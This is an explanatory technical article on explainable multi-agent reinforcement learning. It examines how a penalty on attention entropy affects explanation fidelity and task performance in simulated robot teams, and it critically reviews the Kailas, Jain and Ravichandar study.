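# Explanation quality and task performance in trained multi-agent policies

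## What it means for a team of trained agents to be explainable and effective

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots, vehicles or players in a game, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The environment returns a numerical reward for their actions, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agents so that they collect more of it. In a cooperative task, the whole team receives a single reward. What the agents learn is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, and an engineer cannot tell from those weights why a robot slowed down or whose message made it turn. Methods for explainable multi-agent reinforcement learning are meant to answer such questions. Some only examine the team after training. Others alter the training or restrict the kind of decision rule that the agents may learn, which can make the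 team worse at its task.

### A task in which each robot sees part of the scene

*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) uses a task called blind navigation. Three, four or five simulated robots start at random positions, and each must reach its own random goal without hitting the others. The blind version removes the laser range sensor that robots had in an earlier version, so each robot observes only its own position, velocity and goal. It can steer around another robot only if the two communicate.

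A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. Training maximises the return, which is the total reward the team collects in an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Task performance covers more than the return. For blind navigation, Kailas and colleagues also report the success rate, how often the robots avoid collisions, and how long the team takes.

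The standard mathematical model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the model as having a set of agents, a set of states of the world, and a set of actions and observations for each agent. One rule gives the probability of each next state after all the agents act, and another gives the probability of the observations that follow. The whole team shares a single reward function. In blind navigation, the state contains every robot's position, velocity and goal, but each robot observes only its own. Because one observation can leave out so much, an agent generally needs its history of observations and actions, and a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse (Amato, 2024). The agents' policies together form the joint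 policy $\pi$, whose expected return is $J(\pi)$.

The robots may have only partial information when they act, but the simulator they train in has the full state. Most cooperative methods exploit this through centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the learning algorithm may use the full state but each trained agent acts only on information it receives locally. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as the dominant approach to cooperative tasks.

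Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found that multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) did as well as or better than rival methods on most tasks in four families of benchmarks. MAPPO trains two networks. The policy network picks an agent's action from local information, and the value network, or critic, uses global information to estimate how much reward the team has still to come. After a batch of episodes, the algorithm compares what followed each action with the critic's estimate to calculate the action's advantage. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm makes that action more likely in the same situation, and if it is negative, less likely. A clipping rule keeps these changes small. With a clipping range of 0.2, for instance, raising a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value in one update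 brings no further improvement in the training objective. Agents of the same type usually share one policy network, and the critic is used only during training.

### Three different things that people call interpretability

One way to make a team explainable is to give its agents readable policies, such as short programs, linear formulas or decision trees (chains of yes-or-no tests that end in an action). The literature calls such policies intrinsically interpretable; *TREX* (2026) uses the term for agents whose structure a person can naturally understand. How readable a policy is depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, separate the effort of working out a single action by hand from the effort of reading the whole policy. A very deep tree can be hard to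 read in full even when each action is easy to work out, since one decision follows a single path through the tree. They studied only single agents and found no form of policy that gave the best balance of readability and reward on every task.

Another option is to keep the neural network and train it to be easier to explain. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, did this for ordinary prediction problems, such as estimating house prices. They sampled points around each training example, fitted a straight-line approximation to the network's outputs there, and penalised the network for the approximation's error. Explanations that rely on such approximations then matched the network at least 25% better, and its predictions on new data became slightly more accurate. For teams, Kailas and colleagues instead penalise a network for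 spreading its attention over many teammates. A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes the policy predict named features before it acts. It changes the policy's form and also adds a training signal.

The last option leaves training unchanged and explains the finished policy afterwards. A post-hoc explainer looks, for example, for the few messages that account for most of what a robot did. This does not reduce return, because the policy stays the same. However, as Plumb and colleagues point out, the user has no remedy if the explanation turns out to be poor.

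### Faithful to the policy, or useful to a person

An explanation can be good in two senses, and it can easily be good in one but not the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a language system that highlights words as the supposed reasons for its answers. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the system reached any answer.

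Faithfulness is therefore usually tested without human judges. If an explanation says a robot turned because of two teammates' messages, an experimenter can delete those messages and see whether the action changes, then delete all the others instead and see whether it stays the same. Measures of fidelity are based on comparisons like these. Jacovi and Goldberg want the same test for models described as "inherently interpretable", because that claim also needs evidence. They cite attention, the weights by which a network draws more on some inputs than on others, which researchers took to be self-explanatory until later work cast doubt on it.

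Testing whether an explanation is useful requires people. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that the field prefers to measure fidelity and performance, and that the studies which do involve people mostly ask for their opinion of the explanation. They propose measuring whether people who have seen an explanation can predict the agent's next action or pick its goal from a list, and whether a mixed team of humans and agents gets more done. These measures have flaws too, since a next action may be easy to guess without any explanation, and a team may score well while ignoring the explanations it receives. Still, they would help identify explanations that people like but can't use.

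### What a penalty can cost when optimisation is exact

A regulariser is a term added to the training objective that favours policies with some wanted property besides high return. Let $R(\pi)$ be a number that is large when a policy lacks the property, for instance when its attention is scattered. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = J(\pi) - \lambda R(\pi), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

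where the regularisation weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty counts against return. (Papers that minimise a loss write the same thing with a plus sign.)

Suppose for the moment that training always finds the best policy there is. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest return, and $\pi_\lambda$ the one with the highest regularised score $J_\lambda$, both from the same set of candidates. No policy has a higher return than $\pi^*$, so $J(\pi_\lambda) \le J(\pi^*)$. No policy has a higher regularised score than $\pi_\lambda$, so

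$$J(\pi^*) - \lambda R(\pi^*) \le J(\pi_\lambda) - \lambda R(\pi_\lambda).$$

Moving terms across gives

$$0 \le J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\lambda) \le \lambda\,[R(\pi^*) - R(\pi_\lambda)].$$

The penalty can never raise return, and it lowers return by at most $\lambda$ times the reduction in $R$. Müller and Cayci (2024) give nearly the same proof in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* for a penalty on a policy's distance from a reference policy, and remark that the proof works for regularisers in general.

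Only half of this applies to policies restricted in form, such as decision trees. The best decision tree cannot outperform the best policy of any kind, because decision trees are a subset of all policies, but there is no $\lambda$ to limit how much worse the tree may be.

A hypothetical team with only three policies to choose from shows how the bound behaves. Policy A has the highest return, policy B has almost the same return with a far smaller penalty, and policy C has no penalty but a much lower return.

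| Policy | Return | R | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.2 | 9.88 | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 9.9 | 0.4 | 9.86 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

B overtakes A once the reduction in penalty, $0.8\lambda$, exceeds the 0.1 of return that it gives up, which happens at $\lambda = 0.125$. It stays ahead of C until $0.4\lambda$ reaches 2.9, at $\lambda = 7.25$. Between these two values, the team gives up 1% of its return and R falls by two thirds. Above $\lambda = 7.25$, C overtakes B and the loss of return jumps to 30%.

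At $\lambda = 1$ the bound allows a loss of 0.8, but the actual loss is 0.1. The two agree only at the switching point, $\lambda = 0.125$. The bound limits the worst-case loss but predicts the actual loss poorly. Tighter bounds can be proved for some penalties. Müller and Cayci show that with an entropy regulariser and finitely many states and actions, the loss shrinks exponentially fast as the regulariser's weight goes to zero.

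Two cautions apply when using these numbers in a training run. First, MAPPO maximises a clipped surrogate objective, usually built from rescaled advantages, rather than the return itself, so a weight of 0.01 in the code does not mean 0.01 units of return. Second, R is only a proxy for explanation quality. A fall from 1.2 to 0.4 shows that the optimiser reduced the penalty, but it takes a separate measurement to find out whether the explanations became more faithful or whether an operator can now predict the robots better.

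### Why real training can still gain

The proof compares perfect optimisers, which nobody has for a team. Amato calculates that with only two actions, two possible observations and five time steps, each agent has $2^{32}$ deterministic policies, about four billion, and three agents together have that number cubed. In the worst case, finding the best joint policy takes essentially doubly exponential time. Practical algorithms start from a random policy and improve it until small changes no longer help. A regulariser changes the gradient they follow, so it can lead them to a better policy than return alone would.

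Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, observed this effect in a very simple setting. One agent moved on a 5 × 5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another. The researchers computed the direction of improvement exactly, which ruled out sampling error, yet about 25% of random starts ended with a policy that went for the lesser reward. When they added a bonus for policy entropy, the randomness of the agent's choice of actions, and let it fade during training, none of the runs got stuck. Because the bonus had faded, it did not reduce the final policy's performance.

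An entropy bonus is more commonly justified as an aid to exploration, since an agent that keeps trying different actions is more likely to find a good one. But a bonus kept throughout training can do harm. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions lead to a reward of 1 and the rest to −20. In the bad state, every action leads to −1. Taking only the rewarded actions in the good state earns 2 more than the bad state does, but with an entropy weight of 1, the greater freedom to act at random in the bad state is worth about 2.3. A standard entropy-seeking algorithm settled on the bad state, while PPO, the single-agent algorithm on which MAPPO is based, chose the good one. More training would not have helped the entropy-seeking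 algorithm, because the bad state was the better choice once the entropy bonus was counted.

Simpler regularisers have also worked well. In *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) tried six of them with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, testing each agent in the environment where it had trained. Once they had tuned its strength, a penalty on large network weights clearly improved return in 52.8% of the combinations of algorithm and task and hurt it in none. The gains came mostly on the hard tasks. But batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, hurt return in two thirds of the combinations.

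Some interpretability terms also add information that the reward lacks. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues had an expert label features such as whether an opponent was within range, and trained the policy to predict those labels. The labels give each network direct information about what matters in its observations, whereas a team reward measures only how well the agents did together. The researchers report that this made training steadier and improved play.

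Finally, the proof covers only the environment where the team trained, which may differ from the one where it works. A policy that gives up a little return in the simulator may lose less return when the sensors are noisy. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such a gain from entropy regularisation in two simulated physical systems, though in one of them a large entropy weight reversed the benefit.

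Most of this evidence comes from single agents and from regularisers that weren't designed to aid explanation. A bonus for random actions, for example, has nearly the opposite aim to a penalty on scattered attention. The studies do show that regularisers can improve performance, so if a team does better with an interpretability penalty than without it, the result need not be a mistake.

### Why a team is a special case

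A slightly worse policy usually lowers a single agent's return only slightly. The loss can be larger in a team because each agent is part of the environment that the others face. If one robot's simplified policy makes it swerve late, its neighbour meets a situation that may never have come up in training, and the neighbour's response disturbs a third robot. Zabounidis and colleagues warn that individual agents' errors compound this way. Even without such interactions, if each of five robots independently fails in 1% of episodes, about 5% of episodes contain a failure.

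The same dependence makes learning harder. When one agent changes its policy, the environment changes for the others while they are learning, a difficulty that Amato discusses as nonstationarity. Two robots that meet head-on can avoid a collision if both pass on the left or both pass on the right. If a penalty pushes only one of them to switch sides, they collide, even though each policy taken alone is as good as before. Any loss in return therefore has to be measured on the whole team, with all the altered policies running together.

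## A penalty on scattered attention and what it does to explanations

Kailas and colleagues published their paper in February 2025 and presented a short version that May at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. They cite a user study of multi-robot navigation in which participants wanted explanations that show which agents influence which. Kailas and colleagues tested whether three existing explainers could find these influences in trained teams, then added a training penalty on scattered attention to make the influences easier to find.

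### How a robot weighs its teammates' messages

The policies use a graph neural network, which treats each robot as a node and each communication link as an edge. In these experiments every robot has a link to every other robot at every time step, and also a link to itself. An encoder turns robot $j$'s own observation into a list of numbers $h_j$. (In blind navigation it leaves the observation as it is.) A graph attention layer then combines everything that robot $i$ receives:

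$$h_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\phi h_j .$$

Here $\phi$ is a learned transformation, and the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive numbers that sum to one over $j$. A decoder, another small network, turns $h_i'$ into an action. All the robots share the same three parts.

To calculate the weights, the layer first gives each pair of robots a score,

$$e_{ij} = a^\top\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big),$$

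where $\|$ joins two lists end to end, $W$ and $a$ are learned, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones. A softmax then converts robot $i$'s scores into weights: $\alpha_{ij} = \exp(e_{ij}) / \sum_k \exp(e_{ik})$.

*How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) introduced this version of the layer, GATv2. The original graph attention network applied $a$ before LeakyReLU, which made every node rank its neighbours in the same way, as *A Bird's-Eye Tutorial of Graph Attention Architectures* (2022) explains. If one robot gave robot 3 the most weight, so did all the others, which is a poor rule for avoiding collisions. With GATv2, each robot can attend to whichever teammate is blocking its path.

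### The three explainers

Each explainer produces a mask, which assigns every link a number between 0 and 1 for how far its message belongs to the explanation.

AttentionExplainer requires the least computation. In PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.attention_explainer*, it runs the network once, collects the attention weights and returns them as the mask.

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) searches for a small part of the graph that has the highest mutual information with the network's prediction, which in practice means the part that gives the original output the highest probability. A large graph has too many possible parts to try them all, so GNNExplainer uses a mask that gives each link an adjustable number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent tunes these numbers until the masked network reproduces the original prediction. Extra terms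 keep the mask small and push its entries towards 0 or 1. The mathematical justification assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but Ying and colleagues found that the method often gave good explanations anyway.

GNNExplainer runs a separate search for each prediction. In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) show that such a search can leave out edges the network used, a problem they call hindsight bias. They trained a network to judge whether a graph had more edges of one colour than of another. A single edge of the more common colour is enough to reproduce the answer "more", so a search can discard all the other edges even though the network counted them. On this task GNNExplainer found only 16.8% of the edges that mattered.

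GraphMask, the paper's own method, found all the correct edges, and 98.8% of the edges it picked were correct. It trains one small network on many examples to decide which edges to drop, using only the information available to the original network at that point. The aim is to keep as few edges as possible while the output stays within a set tolerance of the original. GraphMask also replaces each dropped message with a learned baseline message, because a network that has always received many messages can become unstable when it receives few.

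### Scoring an explanation

Let $F(G)$ be the policy's output with all messages, $F(G_S)$ its output when the explanation masks the messages, and $F(G \setminus G_S)$ its output under the complement, where each mask value $m$ becomes $1-m$. Kailas and colleagues calculate four scores at every time step and average them:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = |F(G) - F(G \setminus G_S)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = |F(G) - F(G_S)|,$$

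$$\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta = \mathrm{Fid}_+ - \mathrm{Fid}_-, \qquad \mathrm{GEF} = 1 - \exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(F(G)\,\|\,F(G_S))\big).$$

High positive fidelity means the explained messages were necessary, and low negative fidelity means they were enough by themselves. Delta fidelity combines the two, and higher is better. The last score, unfaithfulness, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Unfaithfulness runs from 0 for identical outputs towards 1, and lower is better.

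Suppose a robot turns left with probability 0.8 when it has all its messages, 0.7 when it has only the ones in the explanation, and 0.3 when it has only the others. The explanation's positive fidelity is 0.5, its negative fidelity is 0.1, its delta fidelity is 0.4, and its unfaithfulness is about 0.025.

Scores like these have a known weakness, which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*: masking produces inputs unlike any the network was trained on. One of their examples is a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. The correct explanation may be just two chemical bonds, but the network was trained only on whole molecules, so its output for two bonds alone may mean little. They show that positive, negative and delta fidelity can all rank explanations wrongly for this reason, and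 propose more robust versions. A robot that trained with five messages at full strength might likewise behave oddly with one, and the fidelity scores can't be used to distinguish this effect from the importance of the missing messages.

The fidelity function in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* counts how often a predicted class changes, and it does not accept models that output quantities. Kailas and colleagues instead use the raw difference in output, so a policy with larger outputs can get larger fidelity scores. This complicates any comparison between a policy trained with the penalty and one trained without it.

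### The penalty and its results

The penalty is the entropy of the attention weights. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{PPO}}_t(\theta) + \lambda\, H(\alpha_t(\theta))\big], \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j,$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is the usual clipped loss of MAPPO and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network. In a team of four, a robot that attends equally to everyone has weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If it shifts to (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy falls to 0.94. Kailas and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 for blind navigation, so this shift would lower the loss by about 4.5. For the other two tasks they set it to 50. They report no results for other values, so the paper can't show how explanation quality changes as the penalty grows.

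In blind passage, the robots start in a cross-shaped formation, go through a narrow gap in a wall and form the cross again on the other side. In blind discovery, they search for a landmark, which counts as found once at least two robots converge on it. As in blind navigation, the robots cannot sense one another. Kailas and colleagues trained teams of three, four and five robots on each task, with and without the penalty, and ran 50 episodes per condition. They compared the results with Mann–Whitney U tests, corrected for the number of tests. They do not mention repeating the training, so the tests compare particular trained policies, and it is unclear how much the results would change in a second training run.

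Without the penalty, GNNExplainer had the highest delta fidelity, while GraphMask had the lowest and was also the least faithful. AttentionExplainer was slightly more faithful than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly less faithful in the other four. The penalty changed these scores.

| Explainer | Positive fidelity | Negative fidelity | Delta fidelity | Faithfulness |
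|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionExplainer | better | better | much better | much better |
| GNNExplainer | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed |
| GraphMask | worse | better | no clear change | better |

With the penalty added, AttentionExplainer beat GNNExplainer on both delta fidelity and faithfulness in all three tasks, and the paper reports little or no loss of task performance.

Kailas and colleagues attribute GraphMask's poor scores to its all-or-nothing masks, which can't show that a robot used a little information from every other robot. That is plausible, but there may be another cause. They describe GraphMask's explanation as a binary mask and don't mention the baseline messages. If their evaluation simply deleted the dropped messages, it exposed the policy to the instability that the baseline messages are meant to prevent. Still, it is striking that GraphMask did worst here, where nobody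 knows which messages mattered, after doing best on Schlichtkrull and colleagues' task, which had a known right answer.

The paper attributes GNNExplainer's mixed results to a difficult optimisation problem, but the problem is small at this scale. With only one attention layer, a robot's action depends on its own incoming links. In a team of five, each robot has five such links, including one to itself, so there are only 32 ways to keep or drop them. A computer could try all 32 at each time step, which would give a reference for judging whether GNNExplainer had failed or the policy had no simpler explanation to find.

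Two further checks used blind navigation. The first examined a team of three at early, middle and late stages of training. Delta fidelity rose over training for both GNNExplainer and AttentionExplainer, and the penalty helped both, especially AttentionExplainer. GraphMask again improved in faithfulness but not in delta fidelity. The second check tested trained policies, without retraining, in teams with one to three extra robots. AttentionExplainer still benefited from the penalty, but its lead over GNNExplainer shrank as the teams grew, until neither was consistently better. Kailas and colleagues suggest that the penalty concentrates attention less well in team sizes not used in training.

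### Does lower entropy separate the explanation from the rest?

The paper also gives a mathematical argument for the penalty. It measures how far AttentionExplainer's mask is from its complement by adding up the absolute differences between them:

$$D(\alpha) = \sum_{i,j} |\alpha_{ij} - (1 - \alpha_{ij})| = \sum_{i,j} |2\alpha_{ij} - 1| .$$

In a team of $N$ robots, uniform attention gives $D = N^2 - 2N$, which Kailas and colleagues prove is the minimum. If every robot attends to a single agent, $D$ rises to $N^2$. Entropy is highest under uniform attention and lowest under single-agent attention, so they conclude that minimising entropy increases $D$. They hypothesise that a larger $D$ improves both positive and negative fidelity.

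The conclusion does not follow. Two quantities can match at both extremes and still move independently in between. Take one robot's $N$ weights, and call the largest $m$. As long as $m$ is at most one half, the robot contributes exactly $N - 2$ to $D$, however it spreads its attention. Above one half it contributes $N - 4 + 4m$. Only the largest weight matters, and only once it passes one half. In a team of four:

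| One robot's attention weights | Entropy | Its contribution to D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.6, 0.133, 0.133, 0.133 | 1.11 | 2.4 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 3.6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |

Going from uniform attention to an even split between two agents halves the entropy but doesn't change $D$. Going from that split to (0.6, 0.133, 0.133, 0.133) raises both the entropy and $D$, the opposite of what the argument predicts. $D$ is flat wherever no agent gets more than half of the attention. The paper notes this flatness only close to uniform attention, and gives it as a reason to penalise entropy instead.

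A weaker claim holds once the penalty pushes a robot's entropy below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the value for an even split between two agents. One weight must then exceed one half, because the entropy couldn't be that low otherwise, and every further reduction raises the lowest possible value of $D$. At an entropy of 0.33, the largest weight is at least about 0.9. Kailas and colleagues don't report the entropies their policies reached, so it is unclear whether any fell below 0.69.

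Even then, the link between $D$ and fidelity remains a hypothesis, as the paper acknowledges. $D$ compares two sets of mask values without accounting for what the messages contain. If a robot gave 0.9 of its attention to a teammate whose message barely affected its action, $D$ would be large, but positive fidelity could still be low.

### Sharpening the weights that serve as the explanation

AttentionExplainer reports the same weights that the penalty sharpens, which may account for much of its improvement. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing* shows that the library applies a mask by multiplying each message by its mask value. In a graph attention layer, the message already includes its attention weight. If the mask also consists of attention weights, each weight is applied twice, so the policy receives $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2 \phi h_j$ when the explanation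 is tested and $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}(1-\alpha_{ij}) \phi h_j$ when its complement is tested. Kailas and colleagues used this library for their evaluation but do not describe how their code applied the masks.

If a robot attends equally to four agents, testing the explanation cuts every message to a quarter of its normal strength, while testing the complement leaves three quarters. The complement is therefore closer to the normal input, so delta fidelity tends to be negative, even though "it drew equally on all four" accurately describes the weights. If the robot attends to only one agent, testing the explanation changes nothing, so negative fidelity is exactly zero, while testing the complement removes the whole input.

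In between, the total weight that survives the test of the explanation is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2$, which is never less than $e^{-H}$, so lower entropy raises this minimum. This argument links entropy to negative fidelity more soundly than the one through $D$, but it applies to any sharp set of weights, whichever agent they favour.

The gain is partly real, because a robot that puts all its attention on one teammate acts on that teammate's message alone, and AttentionExplainer correctly identifies it. But the scores combine this narrowing of influence with the effect of a mask that happens to suit the test better. One way to separate the two effects would be to keep each robot's most attended links at full strength, drop the rest, and compare these hard masks with and without the penalty. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) offers a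 gentler test for graph attention. It sets one link's attention score to zero before the softmax, which weakens the link without removing it, and measures how the output changes.

Kailas and colleagues ran neither kind of control and did not list the overlap as a limitation. The closest substitutes are the other two explainers, which do not copy the attention weights. If the penalty had made the robots' influence on one another much clearer, both should have improved on every measure. GraphMask became more faithful, but GNNExplainer's results were mixed, so the two provide modest independent support.

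### A robot that attends only to itself

The penalty also has an unhelpful solution, because each robot counts as its own neighbour and can bring its attention entropy to zero by attending only to itself.

The structure of the layer makes this a serious possibility. In the formula for $h_i'$, a robot's own observation reaches the decoder only through its link to itself. A blind-navigation robot that attended only to a teammate would therefore lose the information about its own goal. If it attended only to itself, it could still drive to the goal but would avoid the others only by chance. To use both kinds of information, the robot has to split its attention and incur some of the penalty, at least if the layer computes only one set of weights. The compromise with the lowest penalty may be a large weight on itself and a small one on the closest teammate.

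No experiment in the paper tests for this. Kailas and colleagues do not report how much weight the robots gave themselves, nor do they train a team that cannot communicate. With the penalty, the robots in blind navigation avoided collisions in at least 94% of episodes, which suggests that they still used some of their teammates' messages. But without a non-communicating team for comparison, we can't tell how often they would have avoided collisions by chance.

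The gains in positive fidelity do not establish whether the robots still used their teammates' messages either, because their meaning depends on how the code treated a robot's link to itself. If the mask covered that link, then testing the complement of the explanation for a robot that attended mostly to itself would remove the information about its own goal. Its action would change a great deal, and the explanation would score well. However, if the attention layer added the link automatically, PyTorch Geometric would have left it at full strength in both tests. A robot that attended only to itself would then score zero on both fidelities, so the reported gains would be evidence that the robots still used their teammates' messages. Reporting the average self-weight would show directly how much the robots attended to themselves. Computing the entropy over teammates only would remove the incentive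 to do so.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Kailas and colleagues assume that attention weights can explain a decision. Researchers who study language models have disagreed about this since Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They could often find alternative attention weights that highlighted entirely different words but left a text classifier's prediction effectively the same. Shuffling the weights at random also frequently made little difference. They argued that if such different weights lead to the same answer, the original ones do not show why the model gave it.

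Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that attention can be one valid explanation among several. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts this view for a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case. It tests the system's explanations by deleting the sentences that receive the most attention and checking how the predictions change, much as positive fidelity does.

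The most relevant study for a penalty on entropy is *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), in which Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested whether concentrated attention explains predictions better. They used three text classification tasks and replaced the softmax with functions that can set weights to exactly zero. On film reviews, sparser attention agreed less with other measures of which words had influenced the prediction. They suspect this is because the network attends to internal representations of words, and each representation has already absorbed information from many other words. On a scale where 0 means that a single word shaped a representation and 1 means that all words did so equally, the averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. Forcing attention onto a few representations may make the network pack more information into them.

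This objection applies only weakly to the robots' policies. The encoder computes each message from one robot's observation, and there is only one attention layer, so a weight on a message is a weight on that robot's observation. Jain and Wallace also found that attention behaved better in simple networks that take a weighted average of separately encoded inputs, which is close to what these policies do. The objection would apply more strongly if the robots exchanged several rounds of messages, since one robot's message could then carry another's information. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* argues that attention can still be faithful in graph networks of this deeper kind, provided the calculation follows the paths that information takes through the layers.

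Another objection applies even to a single layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues observe that a network can use its weights to rescale messages instead of filtering them. A message with a weight of 0.1 contributes as much as one with a weight of 1 if its numbers are ten times as large. AttentionExplainer uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for this difference in size.

Treviso and Martins argue in *The Explanation Game* (2020) that building the explanation into the model favours faithfulness, since the mechanism that explains the decision also helps to make it. They use attention functions that give some words exactly zero weight, and the remaining words form the explanation. A softmax never reaches zero, so the entropy penalty can reduce the weight on the robots' unwanted messages but can't eliminate it. Kailas and colleagues leave other ways of making attention sparse to future work.

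More recent work on language models gives sparse attention some support. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) penalised attention connections in trained models under a constraint on the loss. The computation for particular tasks then used only a few attention heads and links. The paper still recommends checking performance and interpretability separately from sparsity.

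*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studied teams of language models that change their answers after reading one another's messages. The researchers blocked the models' attention to a peer's message and measured how much of the message's influence remained. The influence disappeared in two models that pass information between words only through attention, but a substantial part survived in a hybrid model that also carries information forward in a recurrent state. The blind tasks are close to the attention-only case, because the robots can affect one another's decisions only through messages, apart from bumping into each other. If the robots had their range sensors back, a teammate could also influence them by coming into view, and their attention weights would not show it.

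## What the attention penalty does to task performance

Clearer explanations are of little use if the team can no longer do its task. Kailas and colleagues compared their teams' task performance with and without the entropy penalty and got mixed results. Some teams did much better with the penalty and others did clearly worse, and the experiment can't show how much of either change the penalty caused. They concluded that the penalty does little or no harm to performance, which understates how mixed the results are.

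### How the paper scores the teams

In blind navigation and blind passage, the robots receive a dense reward, with feedback throughout the episode. The cross formation in passage has five places, so a team of three or four starts in randomly chosen places. Blind discovery uses a sparse reward for finding the landmark. Each robot observes its own position and velocity, plus a yes-or-no signal for whether the landmark is within range.

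In the paper, reward is the total each robot collects in an episode, averaged over the team. In navigation and passage, the success rate is the fraction of robots that reach their goals, and in discovery it is the fraction of episodes in which the team finds the landmark. The collision-free rate is the fraction of episodes in which no two robots collide. Time is the number of steps until the last robot arrives or the team finds the landmark, up to a fixed limit.

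These are the most telling of the results:

| Task and team size | Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 robots | Success rate | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Navigation, 5 robots | Success rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Passage, 3 robots | Collision-free rate | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Passage, 4 robots | Success rate | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| Passage, 4 robots | Reward | 44.5 | 32.1 |
| Passage, 4 robots | Collision-free rate | 0.58 | 0.32 |
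| Passage, 5 robots | Time (steps) | 84.9 | 100.2 |
| Discovery, 4 robots | Success rate | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Discovery, 4 robots | Time (steps) | 95.2 | 134.8 |

Many of the other differences are small. In navigation with three robots, for example, every measure is almost the same with and without the penalty.

### Why success can rise while reward falls

With the penalty, all four robots in passage almost always reached their places, but the team's reward fell by 28% and its robots collided with one another more often. These results are compatible because the success rate depends only on where the robots end up. The three-robot team without the penalty, for example, had a perfect success rate despite hitting the wall in every episode.

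The reward also depends on what happens along the way. If three robots cross cleanly and the fourth never gets through, the success rate is 0.75, but there are no collision penalties. If all four get through but collide with one another, the success rate is 1.0, and the reward may well be lower. Kailas and colleagues do not break the reward down into its parts, so collisions are a likely but unproven cause of the drop. Whether the attention penalty helped this team depends on whether its operator cares more about arrivals or about avoiding collisions.

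In Discovery, the four-robot team took 42% longer with the penalty, but its reward fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. The robots had almost no incentive to hurry, because training discounts the reward for finding the landmark by a factor of 0.9999 per step, so a 40-step delay reduces it by about 0.4%. Some of the extra time comes from failed episodes, which count at the full time limit.

### Fifty episodes or two hundred?

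The reliability of these differences depends partly on how many episodes were averaged. The reported averages don't match the 50 episodes per condition given in the paper's text. Each episode lasts a whole number of steps, so an average over 50 episodes must be a multiple of 0.02. The average time for three robots in passage without the penalty is 45.445 steps, which isn't a multiple of 0.02 but equals 9,089 divided by 200. The other five passage times are also consistent with 200 episodes.

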